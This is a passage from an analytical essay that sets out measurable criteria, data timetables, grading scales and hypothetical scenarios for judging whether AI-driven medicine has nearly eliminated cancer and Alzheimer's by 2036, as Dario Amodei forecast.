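The essay's standard uses new cases because prevention reduces the number of existing patients only slowly. The strict standard deliberately makes no allowance for this, so Alzheimer's isn't a relic under that standard if millions of people still have dementia from it.

Requiring a 95% fall in new cases of Alzheimer's would be too strict because of errors in the blood tests. Suppose researchers follow 50,000 people, about as many as in the Alzheimer Cohorts Consortium. They would find around 850 new cases of dementia a year, of which perhaps 510 would test positive for Alzheimer's and 340 would not. Suppose a drug then prevents Alzheimer's completely, but the test wrongly gives a positive result for 10% of the other 340. The researchers would still record 34 cases, a fall of 93%, so a drug that worked perfectly would miss the 95% threshold.

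With 50,000 people, a 90% fall would leave about 51 cases, give or take 14, which is precise enough for a verdict in most circumstances. But no group of cohorts this large yet examines everyone by the same method, tests their blood and publishes yearly figures, and the worldwide surveys that the strict standard needs are even further away. Unless somebody sets up such a group of cohorts soon, the panel should call the Alzheimer's forecast untestable at that level rather than rely on death certificates.

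To meet the weakest level, a trial must have a main measure chosen in advance, as in Schneider-Joseph's bet, and even the low end of the margin of error should be a benefit of at least 50%. This would rule out a result like trontinemab's 123%.

### When a verdict is possible

The figures for 2036 will arrive over about five years. The dates below assume that each source keeps its present timetable.

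| Figure for 2036 | Present timetable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths, provisional | 2025 deaths published in July 2026 | July 2037 |
| US cancer deaths, final | About 11 months after the year ends | Late 2037 |
| New US cancer cases, early estimate | First look at 2024 from data sent in February 2026 | 2038 |
| New US cancer cases, official | 2023 cases published in April 2026 | April 2039 |
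| New Alzheimer's cases in cohorts | Three to five years after the last examinations | 2039–2041 |
| Five-year cancer survival | Patients diagnosed 2015–2021 reported in January 2026 | January 2041 |

Provisional death figures are already very good. Ahmad and colleagues reported that those for 2025 covered more than 99% of deaths and put cancer deaths at 622,832, up from 619,876 in 2024. These figures are much better evidence than the American Cancer Society's yearly projections, which newspapers quote more often. The society extrapolates from older data, so its projection for 2036 could miss a sudden fall that began in 2034.

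Cancer registries take longer. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Incidence Rates Adjusted for Reporting Delay*, registries in its programme have 22 months after the end of a year to report that year's cases, which become public the following spring. A separate national release has the same delay for cases. This year's edition includes new cases up to 2023 and deaths up to 2024, according to Keep It Sacred's *2026 Annual USCS Release* (2026).

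Registries keep finding missed cases and merging duplicates after they first report a year's cases, so statisticians adjust recent years for the corrections they expect. NAACCR's *Delay Adjustment* (2026) describes the method. Missing cases make progress look better than it is. But the official counts are typically more than 98% complete, so this would matter only if the fall were very close to 95%. The early estimates rely on selected registries and larger adjustments, and the National Cancer Institute offers them only as a first look at the trend.

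Survival figures take the longest to become available. HealthDay (2026) reported the 70% five-year survival rate in January 2026, for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. On that timetable, the first rate to include patients diagnosed in 2036 will appear in January 2041, and it will average them with patients diagnosed as early as 2030.

The panel will be able to establish failure sooner than success. If the provisional figures in July 2037 show cancer deaths down 30%, the cancer forecast will have failed by the essay's standard, and the panel won't need to wait for the registries. If they show a 96% fall, the panel will have to wait until April 2039 for figures on new cases. The only claim anyone could confirm on the day of the deadline is that effective treatments exist.

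The criteria also need a rule for missing data. If the United States stopped publishing comparable cancer statistics, the panel could use the Nordic countries, whose registries have covered entire populations for decades. The FDA could also change drastically. When a trader on the 2040 Alzheimer's question asked what would happen if the agency no longer existed, the question's creator decided that any treatment not forbidden would then count as approved. That rule is too generous, and approval by the European regulator would be a better substitute.

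### Does AI have to be the cause?

Amodei didn't credit AI in the roadshow statement itself, so the verdict shouldn't depend on what caused the change. But many people will care about the forecast mainly as a claim about AI, so the panel should publish a separate opinion on AI's role.

The obvious tests of AI's role are too easy to pass. Manifold's *Which of the following breakthroughs will Deepmind achieve by 2030?* credits Google DeepMind with a cure for cancer, Alzheimer's or diabetes if a major regulator approves its drug. Traders put the chance at 23% in December 2025. The rules don't specify how well the drug has to work, so a cancer drug that added two months of life might qualify. Asking whether researchers used AI at all wouldn't help, because by 2036 practically all of them will have.

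It can also be hard to say who deserves credit for a discovery. In September 2026 Mion reported that Anthropic's Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. If a company spent eight years turning that into a cancer treatment, it would be unclear how much of the credit belonged to Claude.

The panel would first compare the US cancer death rate with its existing trend. If the rate keeps falling at between 1.5% and 2.3% a year, it will be 14% to 21% lower in 2036 than in 2026. If it is actually 30% lower, it will be 11% to 19% below what the trend would have produced (0.70/0.79 and 0.70/0.86), and only that difference needs a special explanation. The panel would then list the treatments mainly responsible for the difference and check when each was first tested in people. The AI systems Amodei was predicting will have contributed little to any treatment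 that entered human trials before November 2026. For the others, the panel would check whether an AI system chose the target or designed the treatment.

This procedure is imperfect because AI could have sped up trials of an older drug, and a change in habits could lower deaths without any new treatment. For Alzheimer's, the trend without AI is itself uncertain. A fall of less than about 40% in new cases shouldn't count as evidence for AI, since a fall of that size occurred in Hisayama without a new drug. A 95% fall would nearly eliminate these difficulties, because no plausible version of the old trend comes close to it.

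### If powerful AI arrives late

The deadline for the roadshow statement should stay the same regardless of when powerful AI arrives. The panel can judge the 2024 essay separately, because it is a different forecast. Amodei presented the essay as what might happen "if everything goes right", and its timeline starts only when powerful AI exists.

If powerful AI arrives at the start of 2034, the essay's ten years run to the start of 2044. In that case, the essay gives reason to expect that the diseases will not be gone in 2036, since Amodei wrote in it that he was "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". If they are not gone, the roadshow statement will be wrong, and the essay will remain untested for another seven years.

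The same rule applies if governments deliberately slow AI down. A defender could fairly say that Amodei had not expected this, but anyone who makes an unconditional forecast accepts the risk that something will prevent it from coming true. If the panel wants to judge the essay later, it should record each year whether powerful AI exists by the essay's definition, because people deciding in 2044 when it had arrived would be tempted to choose the date that suited them.

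### Scoring partial success

If the cancer death rate falls by 60%, simple division puts it 63% of the way to the 95% target. Counting halvings puts it only 31% of the way, because a 60% fall halves the rate about 1.3 times and a 95% fall halves it about 4.3 times. Simple division is a better guide to lives saved, and counting halvings is a better guide to how much work remains. Either number could mislead on its own, so the panel should publish the fall itself with a grade from a scale chosen in advance.

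| Fall by 2036 | Grade |
|---|---|
| 95% or more (90% for Alzheimer's) | Met |
| 75% up to the target | Narrowly missed |
| 50% to 75% | Missed, with major progress |
| 21% to 50% | Missed, with some progress |
| Less than 21% | Missed |

The lower boundaries are also proposals. The 21% boundary for cancer comes from the faster version of the trend in cancer deaths. A similar boundary works for Alzheimer's because new cases were falling by about 13% to 20% a decade in the best American and European cohorts.

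Each disease, measure and region gets its own grade. By the essay's standard, the overall grade for cancer is the worse of the grades for deaths and new cases, with one exception. If deaths and stage 4 diagnoses have both fallen by 95%, the grade is "narrowly missed" even if total cases have risen, because most of the remaining cases are probably early or harmless tumours. The forecast does not count as correct on the basis of "narrowly missed" grades, however many it gets.

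### Checkpoints before the deadline

HIV deaths in the United States fell by about 32% a year from 1995 to 1998, faster than deaths from any other major disease in the earlier comparison. The third column of the table shows how long a fall in cancer deaths could be delayed, assuming they could then fall at that rate for as long as necessary. It is calculated backwards from a 95% cut in 2036. Each checkpoint uses the final death figures for the previous year.

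| End of | Fall in US cancer death rate since 2026, on the usual trend | Smallest fall that leaves 95% within reach at the HIV pace | Cancer treatments, if the forecast is on course | Alzheimer's, if the forecast is on course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | About 2% | None | Lasting remission in nearly every patient in early trials for a common cancer | A drug at least halves the number of people who develop symptoms in a prevention trial |
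| 2030 | 4–7% | 26% | Many strong candidates in trials, and an 80% cut in deaths in at least one randomised trial | A preventive with an 80% effect is ready for wide use |
| 2032 | 7–11% | 66% | Approved treatments of that strength for cancers that cause half of deaths | Many millions of people without symptoms are taking it |
| 2034 | 10–15% | 84% | Nearly all patients receive such treatments, and stage 4 diagnoses are falling steeply | New cases are falling steeply in cohorts |

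Missing the 2028 checkpoint would mean little, particularly for cancer, since the essay allows for drugs that enter trials much later, but missing the 2030 checkpoint would be serious. If the death rate had fallen only 5% by 2029, it would then have to fall by about 34% a year for seven years. That is faster than HIV deaths fell in their best three years, and the decline would have to last more than twice as long.

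The death-rate checkpoints are stricter than the essay's timetable, which allows a decisive drug to enter trials as late as January 2033. That timetable requires deaths to fall by nearly 95% within a year or two of approval. This isn't impossible, but it has never happened with a major disease, and from 2032 onwards anyone defending the forecast would be relying on such a fall.

Betting markets may offer another early sign. *Kalshi Defends Plan to Bet on Lives of Cancer Patients* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Kalshi announced a pilot programme of markets on drug trials and approvals. Kalshi argued that the odds would reflect the evidence better than a drug company's publicity does. If traders in 2031 gave ten new cancer drugs a 90% chance of success, that could be early evidence of progress towards the cancer half of Amodei's forecast.

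But the markets could damage the trials people bet on. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, called betting on a trial in progress "a breach of scientific conduct", and patients might drop out if a drug's odds of success fell. *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (Allyn, 2026) reports that researchers also fear insider trading. Insider trading would make the odds more accurate, but that wouldn't make up for the harm if it gave trial staff a reason to leak results. In any case, most such bets are about whether a drug works at all or wins approval, while the forecast depends on how well it works.

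### Three imaginary results

**Much better treatment.** In 2036 the US cancer death rate is 60% lower than in 2026, but new cancer cases are up 4%. Regulators have approved treatments that meet the 80% standard for cancers that cause 78% of cancer deaths. A drug approved in 2033 cuts the risk of Alzheimer's symptoms by 85%, but only a third of the people at risk take it. New Alzheimer's cases are down 35%, and about 9 million Americans still have the disease.

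**Early detection and a pill.** Every American over 40 has a yearly blood test, and anyone with a confirmed tumour takes a pill that destroys it. US cancer deaths are down 96% and stage 4 diagnoses are down 97%, but recorded cases are up 10%. Worldwide, cancer deaths are down 55%. A preventive treatment has cut new cases of Alzheimer's by 93% in the United States and Europe since 2034, but the number of patients has fallen by only 30%.

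In the **late AI** scenario, powerful AI arrives in 2033. By 2036, cancer deaths are down 20%, in line with the trend, and new cases haven't changed. Nearly every patient in several small trials for advanced lung and pancreatic cancer is in remission, but regulators haven't approved any of the drugs. The best Alzheimer's drug slows decline by 55%.

| Criterion | Much better treatment | Early detection and a pill | Late AI |
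|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: strict relic | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Cancer: essay's standard, United States | Missed (deaths alone: major progress) | Narrowly missed | Missed |
| Cancer: effective treatments exist | Met | Met, if trials included patients whose cancer had spread | Missed |
| Alzheimer's: strict relic | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Alzheimer's: essay's standard | Missed, with some progress | Met | Missed |
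| Alzheimer's: effective treatments exist | Met | Met | Missed |

If treatment is much better by 2036 but both diseases persist, the forecast is wrong, even though medicine has had its best decade ever. About 250,000 Americans would die of cancer that year if the population stayed as it was in 2026, roughly half as many as on the old trend. More than two million Americans a year would still be diagnosed with cancer. Amodei could truthfully say that effective treatments existed for both diseases. He could not easily blame slow delivery for the remaining illness and deaths, because his essay argued that medical treatments, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used".

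The scenario with early detection and a pill is the hardest to judge. In it, hardly anybody in the United States dies of cancer any more, and most Americans would probably say that Amodei had been right. By the criteria, he would be right about Alzheimer's there but narrowly wrong about cancer, because he predicted fewer cases as well as fewer deaths. Someone who finds this absurd could remove new cases from the test, but should do so now. The world would still be far from the target, with cancer deaths down by little more than half.

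If AI arrives late, the prediction for 2036 fails at every level, but the essay's forecast period runs until 2043. If the drugs from the small trials then cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% by 2042, the essay would be right about cancer, and the roadshow statement would have been about six years too early. Investors who had relied on "less than a decade" could reasonably complain.
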